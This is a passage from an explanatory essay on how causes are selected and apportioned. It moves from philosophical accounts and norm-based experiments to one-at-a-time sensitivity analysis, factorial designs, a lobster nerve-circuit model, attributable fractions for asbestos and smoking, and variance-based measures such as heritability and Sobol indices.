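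This argument counts against Mill's total cause as much as against the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one reply, that the absence of the word "cause" from equations proves little. The word "variable" is absent too, and nobody concludes that mathematics has no variables. The main reply is that people can't do without causation, because ideas such as action, responsibility, perception and explanation depend on it. In a practical version of this reply, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. A formula relating barometer readings to storms could be accurate without showing whether pushing the needle up would prevent a storm.

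Many philosophers now accept part of both positions. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* describes a "neo-Russellian" view on which causation exists only at a higher level than fundamental physics. Russell himself allowed in 1912 that one event can be said to cause another in what he called a practically isolated system, one that the rest of the universe does not disturb by more than some chosen margin. A struck match and its flame form such a system as long as the air stays breathable and the matches stay dry. We can name the match alone as the cause only because so many other conditions hold steady.

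### Abnormal conditions and voluntary acts

Conditions that hold steady are close to what H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré called normal conditions in their book on causation in the law. They observed that lawyers, historians and ordinary people would nearly all refuse to call oxygen the cause of a house fire, and would look for something like a short circuit, a dropped cigarette or lightning. People would not agree so well if the choice were arbitrary. Hart and Honoré proposed that two contrasts guide it. The first, between what is abnormal and what is normal for the thing in question, favours the short circuit over the oxygen. The second, between free, deliberate acts and everything else, favours the arsonist over the dry wood.

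The philosopher C. J. Ducasse instead defined the cause as a change sufficient for the effect, and conditions as merely necessary for it. This rule fails for the house fire because the short circuit was not sufficient without oxygen. Hart and Honoré's rule does better, but according to the encyclopedia, its term "abnormal" is so vague that the rule may differ from having no rule only in its wording.

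In 2009 the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe developed the idea in terms of departures from norms, and suggested that these departures are often good places to intervene. *Absence and Abnormality* distinguishes several kinds of norm. An event can be statistically rare, or break a rule about what people ought to do. An alarm clock that fails to ring violates a norm of proper functioning, and a man without a yarmulke in a synagogue violates a custom. Distinguishing these kinds makes the proposal easier to test, but it also means that an event can be normal in one way and abnormal in another.

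Oxygen may not be the best example of a normal condition. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward cites 1991 experiments by the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick, in which people did not consider a factor a cause at all if it was always present. Woodward prefers to compare a match with dry leaves, which are often but not always present.

### "Why this and not that?"

When we judge causes by what is normal, we compare the fire with the ordinary state of the house without having to say so. Contrastive accounts make the comparison part of the causal claim. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why was it Adam who ate it?" or "Why did he eat the apple and not something else?", and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) uses this example to show that the two questions need different answers. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that causal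 claims have four places to fill and are of the form "*c* rather than *c*\* caused *e* rather than *e*\*".

Suppose a fire needs both a match and oxygen, so that Fire = Match × Oxygen, and both were present. Whatever is the same in this case and the case we compare it with can't explain the difference between them.

| Comparison case, with no fire | Match struck? | Oxygen present? | What made the difference |
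|---|---|---|---|
| The same kitchen a minute earlier | no | yes | the match |
| Earlier tests in a laboratory chamber, where technicians strike matches but normally keep oxygen out | yes | no | the oxygen |
| A sealed store without oxygen, where nobody strikes matches | no | no | the match and the oxygen together |

The fire's equation and inputs are the same in all three rows, but the answer changes with the comparison. In the last row, neither the match alone nor the oxygen alone would have made a fire, so there is no single answer. A contrast picks out one cause only if the comparison case differs from the actual one in a single relevant respect.

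The cause we pick out also depends on what we contrast the effect with. Suppose Tom sprinkles potassium salt in a fireplace, Dick throws in a match, and a purple fire blazes up. Dick's match explains why there was a fire rather than a cold grate, and Tom's salt explains why the fire was purple rather than yellow.

J. L. Mackie had earlier called the shared background of a question its causal field. Someone who asks what caused an explosion wants to know what distinguished this occasion from others in the field, so anything that is part of the field can't be the answer. This helps to reconcile Mill with Hart and Honoré, because the selection of a cause looks capricious until we know which comparison the speaker has in mind, and is then fairly predictable.

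The philosopher of science N. R. Hanson imagined four people explaining a road death. The doctor cites multiple haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defective brake, and the town planner tall shrubbery at the turning. Bas van Fraassen took the example to show that which answers are relevant depends on the context. Harding and colleagues argue that all four cite parts of one causal model, and that they choose different parts because their listeners need different things. The barrister's account, for example, would not help engineers design the next carriage.

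Harding and colleagues also show that naming a single cause can tell a listener something about the others. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She answers, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he can now infer that the birthday didn't matter, since Alice would have mentioned it if it had. He can therefore leave the birthday out of his apology.

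### The pen experiments and the effect of norms

Knobe and Ben Fraser tested the role of norms in 2008 with a short story. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, and professors are supposed to buy their own but take them too. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message, but no pens are left.

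Both people did the same thing, and the problem depended on both of them. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused it. When later experimenters changed the story so that professors were also permitted to take pens, participants were significantly less inclined to blame the professor for the shortage. Other experimenters tested the two kinds of norm against each other with a story in which professors were forbidden to take pens but always did, and assistants were permitted to but never did. Participants still tended to name the professor, so the rule mattered more to them than how often each group took pens.

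How normal one factor is also affects how much people credit another. Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues (2015) told participants about Alex, who wins a game only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a certain number. Both things happen and Alex wins. Participants were less inclined to credit the coin when the dice had to total more than 11 than when they had to total more than 2, even though the coin's odds were the same. When Alex could win with either the coin or the dice, the difference disappeared.

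### When abnormality makes a factor count for less

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a formula to explain these results. To judge whether C caused an outcome, people imagine alternative cases, and they imagine normal ones more often. When they imagine C absent, they check whether the outcome would have failed to occur with the other factor left as it was. When they imagine C present, they check whether C would have been enough even if the other factor, A, had varied. If P(C) and P(A) are the chances of imagining each factor as present, the strength of C is:

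- 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A), if the outcome needs both factors;
- P(C), if either factor is enough.

Suppose P is 0.1 for a rare factor and 0.9 for a common one. If the outcome needs both, the rare factor gets a strength of 0.99 and the common one 0.19. If either is enough, the rare factor gets 0.1 and the common one 0.9. The formula therefore fits the usual finding that people favour the abnormal factor, and makes the new prediction that this preference should reverse when either factor is enough.

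Icard and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, each with 480 recruits in the United States. Each participant read one short story in which an outcome needed either both of two factors or only one. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. Participants rated their agreement with "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 to 7. The first experiment used four stories about broken rules, and the second four about unlikely events. Excluding people who failed questions about the story left 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

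| Norm | Structure | Mean rating when the factor breaks the norm | Mean rating when it follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal appeared with both kinds of norm. It counts against the idea that participants were simply expressing blame, because someone who breaks a rule is no less blameworthy when either person's act was enough. Blame or something like it may still play a part. When both acts were needed, breaking the rule had a smaller effect in the only story with a good outcome, in which a car starts, perhaps because people are reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results. Icard and colleagues tested whether participants' ratings fit a formula based on the idea that people sample imagined cases, but not whether people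 actually do so.

*Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a later study with 1,008 participants, tested a more specific prediction. When both factors are needed, the first formula can be rewritten as 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)), so making C less normal raises its strength more when A is also abnormal. The ratings supported this. Breaking a rule raised a person's rating more when the other person had also broken one.

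### Correlation across imagined cases

In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose a rival account in which people imagine possibilities that are both likely and similar to what happened, then judge how strongly the factor and the outcome are correlated across them.

Their running example is a game with two boxes. One holds a green ball and nine black ones, and the other holds four blue balls and six black ones. A player draws one ball from each box and wins only if both are coloured. Alice draws green and blue and wins. If we imagine fresh rounds at the true odds, the correlation with winning is about 0.61 for drawing green and 0.25 for drawing blue. If we stay closer to Alice's round, keeping each ball's actual colour half the time and redrawing it otherwise, the correlations are about 0.72 and 0.52, so green still has the higher one. If one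 coloured ball were enough to win, the correlations at the true odds would be 0.36 for green and 0.88 for blue, the same reversal that Icard and colleagues found.

Quillien and Lucas report that earlier data fit their theory but don't distinguish it well from its competitors, so they ran four new experiments, in which it fitted people's judgements better than the alternatives did. Harding and colleagues derive the reversal by asking which factor a speaker should mention to a listener who wants to control the outcome. Their answer is also the rarer factor when both are needed and the more common one when either is enough.

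### Does this answer Mill?

The experiments show that Mill was wrong to call the selection of a cause capricious, at least for simple stories with two factors. People's choices follow a pattern regular enough for a formula to predict a reversal nobody had looked for. The evidence is mixed on Mill's larger claim that the facts give no ground for the choice.

It supports him where the norm is a rule. In the pen story, the rule about whether professors may take pens changes what people say about the cause, but the shortage depends on the two acts in the same way with or without the rule. In another study that Icard and colleagues describe, people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia made correspondingly opposing judgements about what the people involved had caused. So two observers could agree on every entry in a table like the lamp's and still disagree about the cause, and no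 further fact about the mechanism would settle the disagreement.

Lightning is rarer than dry leaves, which is a fact about the world, but one about many days and many forests. This particular fire needed the leaves as much as the lightning, so someone who names the lightning as the cause is describing fires in general as well as this one. Contrastive claims also have a factual basis. If we compare the kitchen with how it was a minute earlier, the match did make the difference. But the person asking chooses the comparison, as Mill said when he wrote of "the purpose of our immediate discourse".

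Woodward argues that people's selection of causes is often rational as well as regular, because it gives them information that serves their goals. He also thinks they sometimes select causes they shouldn't, given those goals. If so, the rules do more than describe habits, because a description of a habit gives no grounds for calling it a mistake. The ratings alone can't establish this, because they record what people say and not whether it served their goals.

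Hart and Honoré claimed that the contrast between causes and mere conditions is inseparable from all causal thinking. Woodward's discussion of preemption counts against this. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, hers seems to be the one that broke it, regardless of which of them usually throws rocks or is allowed to. Experiments with simulated collisions also suggest that such judgments don't depend on norms. People appear to decide what contributed without using norms, and to use norms when they rank the contributors.

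Most of these experiments also asked people to rate how far each factor was a cause, and a high rating for one doesn't make it the only cause. *Plural Causes* presents evidence that people sometimes select several events together as the main cause. In the example of the lamp with three switches up, every formula here gives the switches the same score if each is up equally often and nobody broke a rule by raising it. "All three" is then a better answer than any one switch, unless someone supplies a comparison that separates them.

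## Varying one input at a time

Experimenters typically isolate the effect of one input by changing it while holding all the others at their baseline values. If the output changes, that input must be responsible, because nothing else differed. On a mathematical model, this one-at-a-time test is a common form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how much a model's output depends on each of its inputs.

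The but-for test gives a yes or no about a particular event, whereas this one measures how far the output moves.

### The test as a formula

Suppose a model computes an output y from k inputs, so that y = f(x₁, …, xₖ). The modeller picks a baseline value for every input and then raises input i by a step Δ. The effect of that input is a finite difference:

effect of xᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ)] / Δ

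This is the change in the output per unit of change in the input. As Δ shrinks towards zero, it becomes the partial derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output in the direction of that input. Many modellers instead take large steps, setting each input in turn to the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. They often draw the results as a "tornado diagram" with one bar for each input.

In the savings account, raising the deposit from 20 to 30 increases next month's balance from 121 to 131. Raising this month's balance from 100 to 110 instead increases next month's balance to 131.1. The effects are therefore 1 and 1.01 per unit, and they would be the same for any other balance and deposit because the equation is linear in both. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) write in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that partial derivatives are a valid measure of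 sensitivity only in linear models.

The account stops being linear if we treat the monthly factor as an input too. Raising it from 1.01 to 1.02 adds 1 to the result when the balance is 100 and 10 when the balance is 1,000. The test gives the correct effect at each balance, but the effect measured at one is wrong for the other. Anyone who reports a single effect for each input assumes that the effect doesn't vary like this, or that the variation doesn't matter. They also assume that each input can change on its own, which is doubtful for correlated inputs such as temperature and humidity, an example from *Sensitivity Analysis* (Tarantola, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2026).

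### Two inputs multiplied

Varying one input at a time fails on one of the simplest models, y = x₁ × x₂. Such products are common, and Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that investment models routinely multiply quantity by price.

At the baseline (0, 0), y is 0. Raising only x₁ to 1 leaves y at 1 × 0 = 0, and raising only x₂ to 1 leaves it at 0 × 1 = 0, so each input appears to have no effect. Yet raising both to 1 makes y equal 1. Similarly, when everything on the gas grill is off, connecting the gas, turning the knob, or pressing the igniter alone produces no flame.

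At the baseline (1, 1), y is 1. Raising either x₁ or x₂ alone to 2 adds 1 to y. Raising both to 2 takes y to 4, an increase of 3, so the two separate changes account for only 2 of that increase.

A rectangle shows where the missing 1 comes from. A square with sides of 1 has an area of 1. Lengthening it adds a strip of area 1, and widening it adds another. Doing both adds the two strips and a corner piece, which is there only because both sides grew. In general, raising x₁ by a and x₂ by b changes the product by

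a·x₂ + b·x₁ + a·b

The first term is the effect of changing x₁ alone, and its size depends on x₂. The last term is the part of the change that occurs only when both inputs move. Inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others or, equivalently, when the effect of changing two together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Whether two inputs interact can also depend on how we measure the output. Doubling the price doubles revenue whatever the quantity sold, so a shopkeeper who measures changes in revenue as percentages sees no interaction between price and quantity. A shopkeeper who measures them in pounds does, because a £1 price rise brings in more when sales are high. With the AND-wired lamp, the interaction remains whatever numbers we assign to "lit" and "dark", because the first switch matters only if the second is up.

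### Detecting interaction with a factorial design

A factorial design runs the model at every combination of the chosen values. With two inputs that can each be 1 or 2, the product needs four runs:

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ = 2 | 2 | 4 |

A one-at-a-time test starting from (1, 1) covers three of these cells and leaves out the 4. With all four, we can measure the effect of x₁ twice. The effect is 2 − 1 = 1 when x₂ is 1, and 4 − 2 = 2 when x₂ is 2. The difference between the two effects, 1, is the interaction. In an additive model, where each input contributes its own amount regardless of the others, the interaction would be 0.

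The full table can also show an interaction that averages hide. In a parity lamp with two switches, raising switch 1 turns the light on if switch 2 is down and off if switch 2 is up. The average effect of raising switch 1 is therefore zero, even though flipping it always changes the light.

With two values for each of k inputs, a full factorial design needs 2ᵏ runs, while a one-at-a-time test needs k + 1. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 runs compared with 11. Testing inputs in pairs is a compromise, but ten inputs make 45 pairs, and testing pairs can miss interactions among three inputs. For example, if a lamp lights only when three switches are all up, and all three start down, raising any two leaves it dark.

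### The answer changes with the baseline

For the lamp with three switches, the result of moving one switch at a time depends on the starting position. The table gives the number of switches that change the light when moved alone from each starting position.

| Switches up at the baseline | OR | AND | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| two | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
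| three | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An experimenter who starts with every switch down will conclude that all the switches work on the OR lamp and none on the AND lamp. One who starts with every switch up will conclude the opposite, from equally correct observations of the same wiring. Flipping any switch always changes the parity lamp, but whether it turns the lamp on or off reverses each time another switch moves.

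Local methods like this one describe a model at only one point among its possible inputs, as Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) note in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. Averaging over many points covers more of the inputs, but the average can be a poor guide to any one point. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) ranked the six parameters of a Lotka–Volterra model, a standard model of interacting populations, by their influence, both over the whole range of parameter values and within each of 262,144 smaller regions. The overall ranking held in only 1,526 regions, fewer than 1%, and was the 53rd most common. It was more reliable where the populations grew slowly.

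### How little of the input space the test reaches

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a geometric objection to varying one input at a time. Suppose every input ranges from 0 to 1, with the baseline at ½. The possible combinations fill a square if there are two inputs, a cube if there are three, and a hypercube if there are more. Changing one input moves us at most ½ from the centre, so every point tested lies within the circle or sphere that just touches the sides. The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, lie outside it.

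With n inputs, the sphere fills a fraction π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1)) of the cube, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. That is about 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, calculated this fraction for two computer models of the world's water. It is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for WaterGAP, which has 30 parameters, and 4.3 × 10⁻²⁴ for PCR-GLOBWB, which has 44. Even these figures overstate how much of the cube the test explores, because its points all lie on a few straight lines that cross at the centre of the sphere.

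These volumes don't by themselves show that the test gives wrong answers. Any finite number of runs fills none of the cube, and in an additive model we can calculate the value at every corner from the points on the lines. The geometry does show that the experimenter never moves two inputs away from the baseline together, and only such runs could reveal an interaction. A one-at-a-time test therefore can't check whether the inputs interact, and relying on it is justified only if they don't.

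### How often researchers test this way

Saltelli and colleagues surveyed papers on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis published between 2012 and 2017. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas and kept the 280 that were suitable. One-at-a-time methods appeared in 34% and global methods, which explore the whole range of the inputs, in 41%. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear method. The abstract gives a higher figure of 42% for papers that explored the inputs inadequately, which appears to leave out that last group. The model was clearly linear in 7% of the papers and clearly nonlinear in 61%.

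Later surveys of single fields found more reliance on the test. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing investments that counts the benefit of being able to wait, expand or abandon a project. Of these, 66% varied one input at a time, 22% varied two, and four papers used a global method. They included only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so the field as a whole may do worse.

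Puy and colleagues found 2,942 papers that used large water models, of which 978 mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords. They read those 978 and found that only 30% had carried out a sensitivity analysis in the main text. Modellers calibrating a model leaned towards global methods, but those studying the uncertainty of its output mostly varied one input at a time.

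Health researchers also tend to vary one input at a time. *A systematic review of mathematical models for soil-transmitted helminthiasis control strategies* (2026) covers 42 studies of parasitic worm infections, 22 of which included a sensitivity analysis. Nineteen of those used local methods and four used global ones. *Health economic evaluation of health promotion and disease prevention in Germany* (2026) found 117 modelling studies with a sensitivity analysis. Of these, 87% varied inputs one at a time and 47% ran a probabilistic analysis, which typically draws many inputs at random together. Many health economists evidently know how to vary all the inputs at once but still use single changes to judge which input matters.

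Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers vary one input at a time. Researchers copy the methods of highly cited papers, and many lack the statistical training that global methods require. Changing many inputs together also makes a model more likely to crash, although Saltelli and colleagues regard crashes as a good way to find errors in it. An honest exploration may also produce an inconveniently wide range of results, such as a cost-benefit analysis that allows both large losses and large gains.

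### Twenty million model circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells in lobsters, produces a repeating three-part pattern of activity called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the parts of such a circuit have to be tuned. They built a computer model with three neurons and seven connections, or synapses. A pacemaker neuron starts each cycle, then the other two, LP and PY, fire in turn.

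The researchers gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their electrical properties. They simulated every combination, a very large factorial design that took several months to run on a computer cluster.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it |
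|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 |
| The three neurons fire in bursts, in the right order | 4,047,375 (20%) |
| In addition, 15 measures of timing fall within the range recorded from 99 lobsters | 452,516 (2.2%) |
| In addition, all 15 measures are within 10% of a chosen fast, medium or slow rhythm | 534 fast, 633 medium, 207 slow |

The circuits in the last row produce nearly the same output as others in their group but are very different internally. Within each group, most synapses still ranged over all the strengths tested. Each of the 150 combinations of the three neurons produced a rhythm within the lobster range for at least one set of synapse strengths.

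The question "Which parameter causes the rhythm?" therefore has no general answer, because the rhythm depends on the balance among many parameters and the importance of each depends on the rest. An experimenter who changes the parameters of one working circuit one at a time may find that the rhythm stops when a certain synapse weakens. In another circuit with almost the same rhythm, that synapse may have zero strength because the other parameters compensate. Some circuits with identical synapses also produced quite different patterns because their neurons differed.

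A few parameters did matter consistently. The synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak. Its conductance exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits with a lobster-like rhythm, although the tested values went up to 100. The corresponding synapse in real lobsters is also weak. The fast, medium and slow groups also had different pacemakers, so the pacemaker is a fairly good single explanation for the rhythm's speed, although the rhythm itself has no comparable explanation.

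The model is a simplification, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that further requirements could reduce the number of workable circuits. For example, they did not test whether the circuits keep working when chemicals in the nervous system alter their neurons, as real circuits must.

Later work supports the main result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) collected model circuits with closely matching rhythms. Seven of the 15 network parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range, although the sample was too small to show how the parameters compensated for one another.

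*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) extended the 2004 model, built 100 circuits with different parameters but similar output, and tested how well each withstood changes. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. Establishing this general difference between the two kinds of parameter took tests from many starting points.

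### When varying one input is enough

One advantage of the test is that it needs few runs, 11 for a model with ten inputs. Tarantola and colleagues estimate that variance-based methods, which divide the variation in the output among the inputs, need about 50,000 runs. If each run takes an hour, the test takes 11 hours on a single machine and the variance-based methods take more than five years.

For an additive model, the test is also exact. If y = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), moving x₁ from one value to another changes y by the same amount whatever x₂ is. An experimenter who has measured each input's effects separately can add them up to predict y for any combination of the tested values. If the model is also linear, changing each input once is enough to predict y for any values.

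Even when inputs interact, the test is reliable for small changes to a smooth model. At (1, 1), raising both inputs of the product by 1% takes y from 1 to 1.0201. The separate effects add up to 0.02, so the interaction accounts for only 0.0001, about 0.5% of the change. When both inputs doubled, it accounted for a third. This is why an engineer can adjust a well-understood machine one setting at a time. But at (0, 0), two steps of 0.01 have no effect separately, and taking both together raises y by 0.0001. The test misses the entire effect, though the error is tiny in absolute terms. The argument also fails for the lamp, because a switch is either on or off and can't be changed by a small amount.

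Staying near a baseline can also keep the experiment realistic, because the working state of a machine or an ecosystem is known to be possible. *Eight quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2026) advises that a local test can usefully describe the effects of a few key inputs, although it misses their interactions. A global analysis can find interactions, but some of its random draws may describe organisms or ecosystems that couldn't exist.

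Much of the remaining weakness comes from using a single baseline. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed repeating the test from many randomly chosen baselines and recording the mean and standard deviation of each input's effects. For the sum y = x₁ + x₂, the effect of x₁ is 1 everywhere, so the standard deviation is zero. For the product y = x₁x₂, the effect of x₁ equals the value of x₂. If the baselines cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, the effect has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. A large standard deviation suggests that a single baseline would have been misleading, but it can come from an interaction between inputs or from one input acting nonlinearly. For example, the effect of x₁ on y = x₁² varies although no other input is involved.

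Random baselines can leave large parts of the input space unvisited. In *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, Yu and Joseph (2026) arrange the baselines and steps to spread the runs more evenly. They keep the one-at-a-time structure because it is the simplest way to find the important inputs without first fitting a statistical model to the results. A design that changes every input between runs covers the space well but can't directly isolate the effect of any one input. They also offer a version that places some runs outside the one-at-a-time pattern, which improves coverage but makes it somewhat harder to tell which inputs matter.

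## Dividing an outcome among its causes

People often avoid naming a single cause by giving each cause a percentage, as when a newspaper reports that a trait is 60% genetic or a court holds a driver 30% responsible for a crash. These percentages make sense only if the outcome can be divided into parts that each belong to one cause, which is doubtful when causes interact. For example, when a square grows in both length and width, the added area includes a corner that neither change would have produced alone.

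### Causes that add and causes that don't

Next month's savings account balance of 121 is easy to divide into 20 from the deposit and 101 from the old balance with its interest, because each part would have been the same size without the other. But the 1 of interest exists only because the account held 100 and the bank paid 1%, so we can't say how much of it came from each.

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill says that causes compose when their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. It is easy to divide an outcome among such causes. His model was mechanics, where a body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Causes can compose even when they cancel out. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the level stays the same, but we can still measure how much water each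 one moved.

Chemistry was Mill's main exception. Hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, which has none of the distinctive properties of either gas. Yet the weight of a compound is always the sum of the weights of its elements. We can therefore attribute about 89% of water's weight to oxygen, but we can't divide its wetness between the two elements.

Mill thought that composition was the general rule and that cases like wetness were special. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin called a similar assumption in biology "a pure a priori prejudice". In his example, two men build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Lewontin considered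 it even more absurd to credit some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment. He concluded that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event.

If two bricklayers build a wall, removing one takes away only the bricks he laid, and the two losses add up to the whole wall. If one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks, removing either man leaves no wall. By this measure each is responsible for 100% of it, which makes 200% in all.

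### Contribution and difference

In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much a cause contributed to an outcome from how much difference it made, two questions that people tend to confuse. He compared the acceleration of a particle under two forces with the height of a person called Jane.

| | The particle's acceleration | Jane's height |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each cause contribute? | Each force contributes its own acceleration | No answer, because genes and environment produce no separate heights to add |
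| How much difference did each cause make? | The same amounts as above | An answer exists once we say what other genes or environment to compare with |

Suppose gravity alone would accelerate a particle by 3 metres per second squared, and an electric field alone would accelerate it by 1 in the same direction. Together they accelerate it by 4. Gravity contributes 3 of the 4, and removing gravity would lower the acceleration by 3, so asking how much a cause contributed gives the same answer as asking how much its removal would change the outcome. Jane's height can't be divided this way, because her genes would produce no height at all without an environment. We can still ask how tall she would have been with a poorer diet, or with her cousin's genes.

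Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, retells a story of Sober's in which a cause's contribution and the difference it makes are as far apart as possible. Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands ready to shoot if Holmes doesn't. Holmes's shot alone killed Moriarty, but it made no difference to whether he died. This is another case of preemption, and it shows why a measure of difference can't always stand in for a measure of contribution.

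### Shares that sum to 170%

Epidemiologists measure the difference an exposure makes by calculating its attributable fraction, the proportion of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without it. The classic figures for smoking and asbestos come from a 1979 study of American insulation workers by Cuyler Hammond and colleagues. *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, a teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University, lists the rates in lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years, or roughly the deaths each year among 100,000 men.

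| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11 | 58 |
| Smokers | 123 | 602 |

Among asbestos workers who smoked, the rate was 602, and it would have been 58 without smoking. The fraction attributable to smoking is therefore (602 − 58) / 602, or 90%. Without asbestos the rate would have been 123, so the fraction attributable to asbestos is (602 − 123) / 602, or 80%. The two fractions add up to 170%.

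In a 1976 paper, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman drew each sufficient cause as a pie whose slices are its component causes. A person falls ill when all the slices of at least one pie are present. We can sort the deaths among smoking asbestos workers by whether the completed pie contained smoking, asbestos, both or neither.

| The pie contained | Deaths per 100,000 man-years | Share of the 602 |
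|---|---|---|
| neither exposure | 11 | 1.8% |
| smoking but not asbestos | 123 − 11 = 112 | 18.6% |
| asbestos but not smoking | 58 − 11 = 47 | 7.8% |
| both | 602 − 11 − 112 − 47 = 432 | 71.8% |

Removing smoking would prevent the 544 deaths in the second and last rows. Removing asbestos would prevent the 479 deaths in the last two rows. Both totals include the same 432 deaths, because taking away either slice leaves those pies incomplete. If every pie contained both slices, each fraction would be 100%. The inherited disorder phenylketonuria comes close to this. It damages the brain only if a person has the faulty gene and eats ordinary amounts of phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, so almost all the damage is attributable to the gene and almost all of it to the diet.

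Sorting deaths this way assumes that neither exposure ever prevents lung cancer and that the four groups of men were otherwise alike. These rates also can't show which causal pie led to a particular insulator's death.

The sum exceeds 100% whenever more deaths need both exposures than need neither, and it varies between studies. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, pooled results from cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Compared with people who had neither exposure, the risk was 2.72 times as high with asbestos alone, 6.42 times with smoking alone and 8.90 times with both. These risks give attributable fractions of 69% for smoking and 28% for asbestos, a total of 97%. The pooled odds ratios from case-control studies, which compare patients with healthy people, give a total of about 116%. *Absence of multiplicative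 interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking*, a review of later studies, reports that the two exposures together added more risk than the sum of their separate effects among British asbestos workers, but not among Quebec miners. The 170% therefore applies to the American insulators, not to asbestos and smoking in general.

Hammond's data also show how much the choice of scale matters. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* calls the effect almost purely multiplicative, because smoking raised the risk about tenfold, asbestos about fivefold and the two together about fiftyfold. The exposures therefore barely interact when their effects are measured as ratios, but they interact strongly when the effects are measured in deaths, which is the scale needed to estimate how many deaths a ban on asbestos would prevent.

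### Shares of the variation

Biologists who accept that nobody can divide one person's height between genes and environment often divide the variation in height across a population instead. The usual technique is the analysis of variance. In Lewontin's notation, slightly simplified, it starts from the equation

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here Y is one individual's height and m is the average height of the population. G is the average height of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average height of everyone with the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part of the deviation not accounted for by the sum of the genetic and environmental terms, and e covers measurement error and chance. Statisticians square the deviations, average the squares over the population and report the fraction that comes from each term. The genetic fraction is called heritability.

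Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gives an invented example with three breeds of plant and three fertilisers, one plant for each combination. The breeds average 55, 50 and 45 units of height, and the fertilisers average 80, 50 and 20. The sum of squares is 150 for breed and 5,400 for fertiliser, so fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variation. Yet a farmer who wants taller plants might do better to spend money on breeds. If the budget covers either switching entirely to the best breed or slightly improving the mix of fertilisers, the breed switch adds 5 units to the average height in Northcott's figures and the fertiliser change adds 3. The 97% reflects how widely the fertilisers already differ across the farm, which has little to do with what the farmer can afford to change.

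Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, apply the same idea to the inputs of a model. For an output y with two independent inputs, they are

S₁ = Var(E[y | x₁]) / Var(y)

S₂ = Var(E[y | x₂]) / Var(y)

S₁₂ = 1 − S₁ − S₂

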